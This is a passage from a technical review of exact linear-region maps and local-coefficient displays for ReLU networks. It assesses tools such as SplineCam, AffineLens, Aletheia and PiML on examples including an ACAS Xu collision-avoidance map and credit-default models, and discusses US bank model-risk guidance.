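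Both tools use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can slightly misplace even an "exact" boundary. Sotoudeh and colleagues suggest a second pass with higher precision where this matters. The VGG maps by Humayun and colleagues describe modified networks that use average pooling and strided convolutions in place of the usual max pooling.

### A turn towards the intruder

The most serious network fault reported in this literature appears on a map of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network takes five inputs describing the positions and velocities of the aircraft and an approaching intruder, and selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Sotoudeh and colleagues fixed the intruder's heading and both speeds, then coloured each intruder position by the resulting advisory.

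Sotoudeh and colleagues noticed an area behind the aircraft where the network responds to an intruder on the left by recommending a weak left turn, towards the intruder. They also saw small patches of "strong right" where they would expect "weak right", and the same on the left. Nobody had planted these faults, and they present them as things a developer can read directly from the plot. They did not confirm the faults independently, for example by simulating an encounter, and call the behaviour only "potentially dangerous".

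They compared the map with DeepPoly, a verification tool that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, but not with a saliency map. DeepPoly left most of the interesting area undecided when they divided the slice into 625 pieces. With 10,000 pieces, it took about seven minutes and still gave only rough boundaries.

A saliency map would have been of little use here. It would show how strongly each of the five inputs affects an advisory's score for one intruder position, but not that the advisory is wrong, and someone would first have to pick that position out of all the others. The decision map helps because it shows thousands of decisions together in a space that a pilot understands. A simple grid of predictions would do the same, so the example supports drawing decisions more than it supports drawing linear regions.

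Sotoudeh and colleagues also mapped how four digit-recognition networks classify blends of three drawings of the digit 5. Each map is a triangle with the original drawings at its corners, and the colours show where the network classifies the blend as another digit. It is less clear here what counts as a fault, because the middle of the triangle is three faint fives on top of each other, which a person might not recognise as a 5 either.

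Exact regions are more useful for repair than a grid of predictions because they can guarantee a correction throughout a region. Sotoudeh and colleagues give the network two copies of its weights, one that sets which units are on and one that sets the values they output. Changing the second copy leaves the regions where they are, so if the corrected network gives the right answer at every corner of a region, it does so throughout the region. A standard optimisation program can find the smallest change to one layer that achieves this. Their example is a digit classifier that should work at any level of fog, where the foggy versions of one image form a line. The guarantee covers only the lines or polygons that the user selects, so a successful repair does not prove that the map had shown the cause of the fault.

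### Threes on the border with two

Humayun and colleagues view points on the decision boundary as images. The network scores two classes equally at each of these points, so the images should look ambiguous to a person. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, the images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both. The researchers take this as a sign of a good decision function.

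Some images on an MNIST network's boundary between the digits 2 and 3 clearly look like a 3, and Humayun and colleagues conclude that the boundary there could be "sub-optimal". A list of misclassified images would have revealed part of this fault, because the network misclassified one of the 3s in the plot as a 2. The straight path from that 3 to any correctly classified 3 has to cross the network's boundary, and the blended images along the path can all look like a 3.

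The boundary images could still show, for example, which features of a 3 the network ignores, but Humayun and colleagues did not explore this. They did not draw a saliency map of the misclassified digit, count the unambiguous images, or retrain the network to see whether the boundary moved.

### Tiny regions and a hard target

Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, drew every linear region of some very small networks. The networks in these drawings have no skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. Each network has two inputs and either two or five hidden layers of five units, and learned one of four mathematical surfaces. Three of the surfaces are reasonable targets. The fourth, sin(tan(x/2)) · sin(tan(y/2)), oscillates faster and faster near certain lines, and they chose it as an "unreasonably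 difficult" function that they expected to cause overfitting.

For two of the reasonable targets, the regions followed the shape of the surface at both depths. The third needed the deeper network, whose five units per layer produced nine similar circular patterns. On the hard target, clusters of tiny regions appeared near the centre, and the regions near the edges were very uneven. Joyce and Verschelde suggest that an overfitting network may divide the input space more or less at random in its early layers and then subdivide the pieces.

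The fault in this case was expected, and the drawings do not confirm that it was overfitting. Joyce and Verschelde do not report training or test errors for the networks they drew. The deeper network has 141 weights and biases, and at the stated spacing the training grid contains about 40,000 noise-free points. A network that small is more likely to underfit the target than to memorise accidents in the data. The comparison included no attribution method, although with two inputs a saliency map would consist of only two numbers per point.

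Dense regions can also be a sign that a network is working properly. Humayun and colleagues trained two identical networks, one to calculate the distance to a simple outline and the other to a convoluted one. The second network developed much finer regions, which let it follow the curves. Architecture also affects the number of regions. In untrained networks with six layers of five units, Joyce and Verschelde counted an average of 207 regions with skip connections and 118 without. Reading a dense map as a warning therefore requires comparing it with the map of a similar network on a similar task.

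### Exact maps and grids of predictions

The obvious alternative to an exact map is to run the network on a grid of points and colour each point by the result. This works for any model, including those that are not piecewise linear, and takes a few lines of code. Its weakness is that a thin region can fall between the grid points. A network with one input and three hidden units shows how easily this happens:

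f(x) = 1000 · [ReLU(x − 0.502) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.508)] − 1

The output is −1 almost everywhere, but it rises to 2 at x = 0.505 and is positive between 0.503 and 0.507. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 misses this positive strip because its nearest points are 0.50 and 0.51, where the output is −1. An exact method finds the strip because it solves directly for the switching points 0.502, 0.505 and 0.508. Sotoudeh and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot know in advance how fine a grid has to be.

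Random sampling can also miss small regions. If a region covers one ten-thousandth of a slice, 10,000 random points will all miss it about 37 per cent of the time. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds that small regions can be concentrated near decision boundaries, where they matter most, and that random sampling becomes exponentially less efficient at finding them as the number of input dimensions grows.

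An exact method has less advantage over a grid for drawing a picture than for a calculation. For one of the networks, the triangle between the three fives contains 665,990 regions. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a triangle covers at most half a million pixels, so there is less than one pixel per region and most regions disappear. A program can still search the full list of regions for a wrong decision that no reader could see, but an analyst who only wants to look at the picture loses little by using a fine grid.

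### Other tools, and the cost of more dimensions

Pukowski and Lu (2023), in *SkelEx and BoundEx*, store a network as a "skeleton", the points and lines where its slope changes, together with the output value at each corner. SkelEx builds the skeleton one layer at a time. To apply a ReLU, it cuts each region where the value crosses zero, sets the negative corners to zero, and merges neighbouring regions with the same slope. To form the input of the next layer, it overlays the skeletons of all the units and adds their weighted values. BoundEx then compares the class scores in each piece and draws the boundary where the highest-scoring class changes.

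Because of the merging, SkelEx produces regions with different formulas, while SplineCam separates regions by activation pattern. Pukowski and Lu usually found the same number of regions either way. They tested SkelEx on toy data and on a small dataset about balance scales, reduced to two inputs, and they report no faults in the models. Their most useful observation is that most of the lines in a skeleton play no part in the decision boundary. Sattelberg and colleagues illustrate this with a four-point problem that networks with 2, 20 and 100 hidden units can all solve, so nearly all the regions in the largest network are unnecessary for the task.

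AffineLens goes beyond flat slices. Wei and colleagues start with one region inside a box, use linear programming to find which of its sides are real borders, and step across each side into the neighbouring region. They repeat this until no new regions appear, and then divide every region again by the units of the next layer. They prove that the search reaches every region in the box. The price rises steeply with the number of inputs, as their counts for a single layer of 64 units show:

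| Inputs | Regions in the box |
|---|---|
| 2 | 742 |
| 3 | 15,800 |
| 4 | 188,312 |
| 5 | 2,149,855 |

Wei and colleagues use the tool to compare architectures and to follow a decision boundary during training. They do not report a fault in any model.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network has more than one region. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can even approximate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. These results concern the full input space, with any number of inputs. They do not rule out quick maps of a plane, which a layer of n units can divide into only about n²/2 cells, and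 they help explain why most tools stop at two dimensions.

The *parx* package (Mylius-Kroken, 2026) offers a choice between an exact search and a fast scan. The scan runs the network on sample points and, according to the documentation, "may miss low-density regions". If the sample points are the user's own data, the missed regions contain none of that data, and some users will not mind losing them. The package is an early release and handles only plain stacks of linear layers and ReLUs.

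### Choosing the slice

The ACAS Xu map is readable because its two axes are physical directions and the network has only three other inputs. Sotoudeh and colleagues analysed eight slices, one for each combination of four relative headings with slow or fast aircraft, and a developer could view many more. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so a two-dimensional slice leaves out 782 independent directions.

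Boundaries therefore look further away in a slice than they are. If the boundary near an image is flat and w is the vector of local coefficients, the true distance to the boundary is |f|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The distance within the slice is |f| divided by the length of w's projection onto the slice, which is shorter than w. For a randomly oriented two-dimensional slice of a 784-dimensional space, the projection's squared length is on average 2/784 of ‖w‖², so the boundary typically appears about 20 times too far away. It may well fall outside the picture, so an image can look safe on a map even when a tiny, well-chosen alteration would change its class.

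A slice that contains the direction w avoids this error as long as the local formula holds all the way to the boundary. The signed gradient gives that direction, so attribution can help choose the slice. For a slice through three chosen images, an analyst can calculate how much of w lies in the plane before trusting any distance on the map.

Humayun and colleagues tested whether a slice's orientation matters. Around each of five training images, they drew 20 randomly oriented slices through VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and calculated the average region size in each. These averages varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than the sizes of individual regions did within a slice. They suggest that a single slice could be enough for such statistics. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because averages vary less than individual values. Averaging 100 independent values, for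 example, reduces the variation tenfold. The test also covered only region size, and a decision boundary that crosses one slice can miss another. In one of their drawings of the cat classifier, the boundary moved out of the picture between epochs 100 and 150 of training.

Real data are also rare on a map of images. The triangle between three fives normally contains only three real images, at its corners, and the hundreds of thousands of regions between them show how the network responds to blends of those images. Joyce and Verschelde measured how often real images share a region. For plain networks with three layers of 32 units, an average of about 3,200 of the 10,000 MNIST test images fell in a region that also contained a training image. For greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, the average was 7 out of 10,000. Using three nearby images of the same class makes the blends more realistic than using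 three unrelated ones, but the map then covers less of the space.

Some slices have little connection with recognisable images. For their maps of CIFAR-10 networks, Wei and colleagues picked two of the 3,072 input values at random. The regions of convolutional networks formed a more regular, grid-like pattern than those of fully connected networks. This difference may reflect a property of the architecture, but changing two colour values barely alters a photograph, so such a map is unlikely to expose an important mistake.

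### What the colours show

Colour determines which faults a reader can see. Sotoudeh and colleagues colour by decision, so a reader can see a turn in the wrong direction. Joyce and Verschelde use arbitrary colours only to separate neighbouring regions, so a reader can judge the regions' size and shape but not whether any output is wrong. Pukowski and Lu colour each corner of the skeleton by the step that created it. Sattelberg and colleagues draw a separate panel for each layer and give each unit its own colour, so a reader can trace a bend in the decision boundary back to the earlier unit that caused it.

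The built-in options for colouring a map in *parx* include the overall size of the local coefficients and the number of active units. The first would highlight regions where a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. To see that predicted risk rises with the credit score in some regions, a lender would need a map coloured by the sign of the credit score's coefficient, or a plot of the coefficients, because neither of these options shows the sign.

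## Coefficient plots and region tables for tabular models

For a lending model, a coefficient plot shows the sign of the credit score's coefficient in many linear regions at once, however many inputs the network has, but it doesn't show where a region lies or which regions touch. Sudjianto and colleagues built a set of these displays for tabular data into Aletheia. Most of Aletheia's functions later went into PiML, a Python package for interpretable models. The PiML documentation page *ReLU Neural Network* describes several of the same displays, along with a violin plot and a pairwise plot.

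Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers' own examples. In these, the displays showed that some networks had far more regions than the task needed, but they didn't show any coefficient with a harmful sign.

### From training rows to a region table

Aletheia finds regions by running every training row through the network and grouping the rows that share an activation pattern, rather than searching geometrically as SplineCam does. It then computes the local linear model for each group's region, the same formula that OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, extracts. The work grows with the number of rows, so 55 features cause no difficulty. However, Aletheia misses every region without a training row, and a new applicant can fall in one of those.

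The region table lists one region per line, largest first. The extract below comes from a network with two hidden layers of five units that predicts default on home loans from 55 features. The default shares are far above the 1 per cent in the original data because Sudjianto and colleagues discarded most of the non-defaulting loans to make the two outcomes equally common.

| Region | Loans | Share that defaulted | Local AUC | Global AUC |
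|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,303 | 0.461 | 0.791 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.043 | 0.641 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 218 | 0.825 | 0.628 | 0.768 |
| 9 | 155 | 0.935 | 0.579 | 0.823 |
| 12 | 121 | 0.793 | 0.775 | 0.796 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulting loan a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulting one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Local AUC measures how well a region's formula does on that region's rows, and global AUC measures how well it does on all the training rows. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a house price, mean squared error replaces AUC.

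The full table also gives the standard deviation of the outcome. In a classification task, a value of zero means the region has only one row or only one class. Such a region has no local AUC, because it has no two loans with different outcomes to compare.

The number of regions varied widely between examples:

| Data | Features | Hidden units | Training rows | Regions | Regions with one row or one class |
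|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home lending | 55 | 10 | about 6,600 | 62 | 23% |

The FICO dataset contains 9,871 records that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 challenge on explainable machine learning. The network trained on them had almost one region per training row. Only about 134 regions contained both outcomes, and together these can contain at most about 610 training rows, because every other region contains at least one. Aletheia's coefficient plot leaves out regions with only one row or one class, so for this network it covers less than 8 per cent of the training data.

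The network still had a test AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.833 on the training data. A high region count doesn't by itself make predictions erratic, because neighbouring regions can have nearly identical formulas.

### Local against global performance

Sudjianto and colleagues use the two AUC columns to judge how well a region's formula works in other regions. They say a formula has "poor extrapolation strength" if it does well locally but badly globally, and good extrapolation strength if it does well on both. If it does badly locally but well globally, they call its extrapolation strength "extraordinary", and they place six of the ten largest FICO regions in this class. In the circles example, the formulas of the largest regions do well locally but have a global AUC near 0.5, because no straight line can separate an inner circle from an outer one.

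The "extraordinary" label has a less impressive explanation, which is that borrowers within a region resemble each other and are therefore harder to rank. Suppose one formula correctly sorts borrowers into four equal groups with default chances of 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent. Its AUC is 0.85 over all borrowers, but only 0.66 in a region that contains just the two safer groups or just the two riskier ones. The formula is equally correct for all four groups, but the table would make it look worse within its own region than across all borrowers.

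A region's local AUC is noisy when the region contains few examples of one class. Region 9 of the home-lending network contains only about ten loans that did not default, so its local AUC of 0.579 has a standard error of about 0.09.

Global AUC also cannot detect when every score is too high or too low by the same amount, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews. In one region, 98 per cent of the test reviews were positive. Applied to all the test reviews, that region's formula ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.964, but its accuracy was only 0.686 because the cut-off was in the wrong place.

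PiML's documentation uses the two columns to judge whether a network is needed. The largest region in its example has 5,153 training rows, a local AUC of 0.584 and a global AUC of 0.735, and the documentation concludes that a simpler model may be good enough. That may well be true, but the four groups of borrowers show that the gap between the two AUCs isn't enough to establish it. An analyst can check this directly by fitting the simpler model and comparing it with the network on test data. To find out whether a region needs its own formula, an analyst can test that formula and its neighbours' formulas on the same rows.

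### Reading the coefficient plots

In a parallel coordinate plot, each feature has a vertical axis and each region has one line, which crosses every axis at the region's coefficient for that feature. The plot for the small two-input network has four lines, which cross the x1 axis at 1, 2, −1 and 0, and the x2 axis at 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Sudjianto and colleagues give three rules for reading such a plot. Large coefficients with the same sign mark an important feature, and if every coefficient has that sign, the feature's effect runs in one direction. Large coefficients with mixed signs mean the feature's slope differs between regions. If most coefficients are close to zero, the feature could be removed from the model. No line falls below zero on the x2 axis, so raising x2 never lowers the output of the small network.

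That conclusion is safe because the plot includes all four regions. On real data, the plot omits regions that have no training rows and regions that Aletheia filters out, and a coefficient's sign may differ there. A real sign change isn't always a fault. For example, a suppressor variable's coefficient can have an unexpected sign because the variable is correlated with another feature.

Mixed signs on the x1 axis could mean that x1 has a curved effect or that its effect depends on x2. PiML's pairwise plot helps to separate the two. It has four panels for a chosen pair of features, and each point is a region. The height of the point is the region's coefficient for one feature, and its horizontal position is the average value of the same feature or of the other one. If the rows cover the unit square evenly, the coefficient of x1 in the small network rises steadily with the average of x2:

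| Region | Average x1 | Average x2 | Coefficient of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.50 | 0.17 | −1 |
| Left | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2 |

The same coefficients show no clear trend when plotted against the average of x1, since the two regions at 0.50 have the lowest and highest coefficients, −1 and 2. The plot therefore suggests an interaction between x1 and x2. It works less well when the two features are strongly correlated, because a trend against one will usually also appear against the other.

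The local linear profile plot shows one feature in more detail. For feature j, each region r contributes the line

wⱼ(r) · x − the average of wⱼ(r) · xⱼ over the training rows in region r

Subtracting the average makes every line pass through zero at the region's average value of the feature. The slopes are then easy to compare, but the heights no longer show which region has the higher predicted risk. Aletheia draws the feature's distribution in each region below the lines, so a reader can see where data support a line. But it scales each distribution separately, so a region with five rows can look as large as one with 500.

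Joint importance reduces each feature to one number. If nᵣ is the number of training rows in region r and b(r) is the region's intercept, the formula is

JI(xⱼ) = Σᵣ nᵣ · wⱼ(r)² / T

T = Σᵣ nᵣ · b(r)² + Σⱼ Σᵣ nᵣ · wⱼ(r)²

The intercept's share is Σᵣ nᵣ · b(r)² / T, and all the shares add up to 1. Suppose 50 training rows of the small network fall in the right wedge, 30 in the top wedge and 20 in the bottom wedge. The weighted sums are 190 for x1, 590 for x2 and 185 for the intercept, so the shares are 0.20, 0.61 and 0.19. PiML's documentation describes the squared sum without the row counts or the intercept. For the same three regions, that version gives shares of 0.30 for x1 and 0.70 for x2. Both versions remove the signs by squaring, so a feature with a mix of positive and negative slopes can have the same importance as one with a steady effect.

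Aletheia's polar coordinate plot shows which regions have similar formulas. Each point represents a region. The region's coefficients determine the point's direction, and the number of rows in the region determines its distance from the centre. In the small network, the right wedge points at about 72 degrees, the top wedge at 45 and the bottom wedge at 135. The left wedge has no direction because both of its coefficients are zero. Regions with coefficients (1, 1) and (10, 10) have the same direction because their coefficients are proportional, even though the output is far more sensitive to the inputs in the second region.

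With more than two features, Aletheia uses principal component analysis to compress each region's coefficients to two numbers before plotting them. This keeps the two combinations of coefficients that vary the most between regions, so two regions can line up in the plot and still differ in a feature that the compression discarded. Sudjianto and colleagues found several groups of aligned regions for the Boston house prices, which suggested merging the regions in each group, while the regions for the circles data pointed in every direction.

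PiML can also explain one row at a time. It plots each feature's coefficient and its effect, which is the gradient × input score, and can optionally centre the effects. In the documentation's example, the feature with the largest coefficient did not have the largest centred effect.

### Units, weights and hidden lines

The ranking of features in all of these displays can depend on their units. For example, the score for default in one region might change by 0.00002 per dollar of income and by 0.05 per year of age. The coefficient for age is 2,500 times larger, so on a shared vertical scale the one for income looks like zero. If the standard deviations are $30,000 for income and 10 years for age, multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives 0.6 for income and 0.5 for age, which ranks income first.

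Joint importance squares the coefficients, which magnifies differences in their scale. Income accounts for less than one six-millionth of the two features' combined importance when the coefficients are raw, but 59 per cent when they are standardised.

Standardising can make a rare yes-or-no feature look minor even when it makes a great difference to the loans that have it. The home-lending data include yes-or-no features, such as whether a loan is a balloon loan. If 1 per cent of loans have such a feature, its standard deviation is about 0.1, and a coefficient of 2 shrinks to 0.2. The choice of standard deviation also matters, because using the one from a region where incomes vary by only $5,000 reduces the standardised coefficient of income from 0.6 to 0.1. PiML can draw some of its plots in the original units, which suit a question about one feature, such as the effect of 20 extra points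 of credit score, but comparing features requires standardised coefficients.

The order of the axes in a parallel coordinate plot matters because readers mostly compare neighbouring axes. With 35 features, any one order places only 34 of the 595 possible pairs side by side. Aletheia keeps the column order by default, while PiML draws only the ten most important features. PiML's plot is easier to read, but it can leave out a feature that matters a lot in one region and hardly at all elsewhere. The slope of a line between two axes has no meaning of its own, because swapping the axes changes it. Experiments with readers are needed to determine how accurately people read such plots.

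Overplotting gets worse with more regions. The home-lending plot has 48 lines and the FICO plot about 134, even without the regions that have only one row or one class. The largest home-lending region covers 2,303 loans but gets one line, the same as a region with a handful of loans. Making each line's width proportional to its region's row count would show the difference in size.

PiML's violin plot shows the distribution of each feature's coefficients, with every region weighted by its size. This weighting is sensible for showing how features affect predictions for most borrowers, but it can hide a fault in a small region. For example, if predicted risk rises with the credit score in a region with 20 of 5,000 rows, that region makes up only 0.4 per cent of the violin. An unweighted plot draws it as a separate line. The violin also doesn't show which coefficients of different features occur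 together.

PiML's profile plot includes only the 30 largest regions. For the home-lending network, this omits few of the training rows, because the 16 largest regions contain 91 per cent of them. For the FICO network, the 30 largest regions contain at most about 500 of the 7,900 rows, since each of the other 7,393 regions contains at least one. The plot looks equally complete in both cases. Printing the percentage of rows covered would show readers how much is missing, and sorting the regions by coefficient instead of size would bring coefficients with unexpected signs to the top.

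### Merging and flattening

Aletheia tries to make large networks readable by merging their regions. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the centre of each region, which is the average of its training rows, and links each region to its nearest neighbours.
2. It repeatedly joins linked groups of regions with similar coefficients and intercepts until a chosen number of groups remains.
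3. It adds each small group, for example one with fewer than 30 rows, to the nearest large group.
4. It fits a new linear or logistic regression to the outcomes in each group.

A search over values from 1 to 20 sets the number of groups. When a new row falls in a region that had no training rows, Aletheia uses the row itself as the region's centre and looks for the nearest known regions.

Units also affect which regions the algorithm merges, because it measures similarity as the ordinary distance between lists of coefficients. Suppose income has a coefficient of 0.00002 per dollar in one region and −0.00002 in another. These differ by only 0.00004. Age coefficients of 0.05 and 0.06 differ by 0.01, which is 250 times as much. With raw units, the algorithm would readily merge two regions in which income has opposite effects.

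Flattening then builds a new network with a single hidden layer, in which each unit starts with the formula of one merged group. A regression sets the output layer, and further training adjusts all the weights. Several units can be on for the same row, so the row's prediction generally mixes the formulas of several groups. The new network is also a ReLU network, with its own exact regions. Knauth (2020), then a Wells Fargo intern, similarly used the linear equations of a large network to transform the inputs and reported comparable results.

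Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on each of four datasets. The averages on test data were:

| Data and measure | Network | Merged | Flattened | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave, squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.3 |
| Simulated circles, AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices, squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit data, AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 1.6 |

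Merging improved the predictions only on the FICO data, by about half the standard deviation between repetitions. On the wave it raised the squared error by 48 per cent. Sudjianto and colleagues describe the results on the other datasets as close to those of the network. This is fair for the house prices but too favourable for the wave and the circles. One clear benefit of flattening was that, in all four cases, the small network predicted better when it started from the merged formulas than when it started from random weights.

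In the FICO run that Sudjianto and colleagues plotted, merging reduced the network's 7,423 regions to a single group with one logistic regression. They conclude that a deep network is too complicated for these data, and the result supports them. But a logistic regression on a single group is a logistic regression on all the training data, which an analyst can fit in one line of code without examining the network. Comparing that regression's test AUC with the network's would have led to the same conclusion.

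Zhao and colleagues instead reduced the number of regions by adding an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Without it, their review classifier had 621 regions and a test accuracy of 0.907. A small penalty cut the number of regions to 25, and the one they finally chose cut it to six, with an accuracy of 0.9067. Three of the six regions contained only one test review each.

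No refitting follows this kind of simplification, so the coefficients still describe the classifier exactly. Applying the largest region's formula to every test review also gave an accuracy of 0.9067, so the other five regions did not measurably improve accuracy. PiML offers the same penalty as a setting and recommends starting with a fairly large network and simplifying it with the penalty.

### Three groups of home loans

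Of the examples in the Aletheia paper, the home-lending case study is the closest to a check that a bank would carry out. Sudjianto and colleagues drew profile plots for the two most important features. Predicted default fell as the credit score rose, and it rose with the forecast loan-to-value ratio. Both effects agree with business knowledge, so the model passed the check on these two features. The case study therefore can't show how well the plots would reveal a faulty model.

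Merging reduced the 62 regions to three groups:

| Group | Loans | Share that defaulted | Local AUC | Global AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,602 | 0.460 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| 1 | 747 | 0.904 | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| 2 | 219 | 0.146 | 0.987 | 0.736 |

Sudjianto and colleagues interpret the groups as borrowers of middle, low and high credit quality. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio matter most in group 0. In group 1 the main factor is whether the borrower has fallen behind on payments, and in group 2 it is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. They take the higher local AUCs as a sign that the groups are distinct, but in their table the local AUC is lower than the global AUC for group 0, which contains 85 per cent of the loans.

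The findings for group 2 need the most caution. The group contains only about 32 defaults, while its regression has 55 candidate features. The AUC of 0.987 was measured on the same loans used to fit the regression. A penalty on the coefficients limits overfitting, but the case study does not show that the loan's date would remain important for this group on new loans.

Test AUC rose from 0.8316 for the original network to 0.8388 after merging, and the flattened network, with three hidden units, scored 0.8368. However, the paper's description of the model gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which is higher than the merged result. Sudjianto and colleagues don't explain the difference. Merging helped if the first figure is right but did slight harm if the second is, and there are no repeated runs to show whether it helped.

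It is also unclear whether three groups are better than one. On the training loans, the formula for group 0 had an AUC of 0.854 when applied to all of them, while the three formulas together had 0.8532. The case study doesn't include a single logistic regression for all the loans, which is the comparison a lender would most want to see.

### Refitted coefficients and their p-values

The last step of merging changes what the plots describe, because it replaces coefficients that come from the network's weights with coefficients from new regressions fitted to the outcomes. The merged model therefore uses the network only to sort rows into groups. Sudjianto and colleagues make this point when they explain that a lookup table assigns the original regions to the merged ones.

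A plot of the merged model's coefficients is what a bank needs if it intends to use that model. If the bank intends to use the network instead, the plot could miss a wrong sign in the network, because the refit may have removed it from the merged model. This can happen even when the two models have similar AUCs, since they can rank borrowers equally well overall and still disagree about many individuals. Comparing their predictions row by row would measure the disagreement, but the published results don't include this comparison.

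Merging also usually makes the model discontinuous. The network's formulas give the same prediction wherever two regions meet, but separately fitted regressions generally don't. The merged model can therefore give noticeably different predictions for two nearly identical applicants on either side of a border between groups.

The statistical tests are a second problem. Aletheia treats each merged group as an ordinary regression and calculates a standard error for every coefficient. It divides the coefficient by its standard error to get a p-value, and uses the standard error to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. In one group of the circles data, the coefficient of x1 is 4.36, with an interval from 2.80 to 5.92.

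These formulas assume that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. In Aletheia, training the network on the outcomes creates the regions, the algorithm groups them by their coefficients, and the tests then use the same outcomes again. If an analyst picks the strongest of ten independent groupings, a feature with no effect will reach a p-value below 0.05 about 40 per cent of the time. Aletheia's search is different, and Sudjianto and colleagues don't measure how it affects the p-values. A strong slope like the one in the circles data would probably survive a stricter test, but a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence of an effect.

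To avoid the problem, an analyst can train the network and form the groups on one part of the data, then fit the regressions and compute their p-values on the other. Resampling can also work if every repetition includes the training and merging. For the house prices, Sudjianto and colleagues calculated intervals from 100 resampled datasets, but they don't say whether they repeated those steps. A p-value from any of these procedures concerns the relation between a feature and the outcome in the data. The network's own coefficients have no sampling error as a description of the network, because the weights determine them exactly.

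### US bank guidance and documented use

US regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Sudjianto and colleagues wrote under the 2011 guidance and describe interpretability as a requirement in a regulated bank.

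The Federal Reserve's current text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is less specific. Validation still includes conceptual soundness, which covers a model's design, assumptions, data and testing during development. Evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with real events. A region table or coefficient plot could count as an interpretability measure, but the guidance doesn't mention local linear models or any attribution method and sets no standard for faithfulness. A single logistic regression would have been a natural benchmark for the home loans.

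The guidance contains no enforceable standards and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to a ReLU network that predicts default. A newer OCC framework, issued on 4 November 2026, covers generative and agentic systems (Jones Day, *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026).

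Examiners have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026). The sources said the regulators rely on existing frameworks, including the one for model risk.

There is some evidence that Wells Fargo has used these methods internally. A Risk.net article, *Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models*, reports that a research team at the bank had "begun deploying" an explanation technique for deep learning models. The bank hoped the technique would let it use more complex models for credit decisions, which suggests it was not yet doing so. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) again evaluates the conceptual soundness of a home-lending network, but as a case study. None of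 these accounts identifies a production lending model that a bank approved or rejected because of a region table or coefficient plot.

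## Measured comparisons of accuracy and stability

Researchers can compare explanation methods without a human judge, for example by using a program to check whether an explanation reproduces the network's output or changes between two nearly identical inputs. Exact local coefficients reproduce the output perfectly, but they can change abruptly from one input to the next. They are also worse than some attribution methods at predicting the effect of removing large parts of an image.

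### OpenBox against LIME

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, one easy to tell apart (ankle boots and bags) and one hard (coats and pullovers). For each pair they trained a network with ten hidden units on 8,000 images. LIME was too slow to explain all 6,000 test images within 24 hours, so they used a random sample of 600 per pair.

The first test compared a probability calculated from each explanation with the network's own prediction. OpenBox matched the network on every image. This was guaranteed, because its formula is the network's own formula for the region containing the image, so the test is informative only about LIME. LIME's fitted model was slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, which are harder to separate. Some of its "probabilities" were below 0 or above 1.

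The second test compared the explanation of each image with that of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. OpenBox scored exactly 1 for about half the images, because both images in the pair lay in the same region. LIME's similarities were clearly lower throughout. OpenBox's result depends on these networks having few regions, with 78 and 23 activation patterns. In the FICO credit network, which had almost one region per training row, neighbours would rarely share a region. The measure is also limited because a method that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect score.

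For the third test, Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and recorded how much the prediction changed. Zeroing OpenBox's top pixels changed the predicted probability more than zeroing LIME's, and it changed the predicted class of more images. The lead was larger for boots and bags, where nearly all the predictions were close to 0 or 1, so LIME had little slope to fit.

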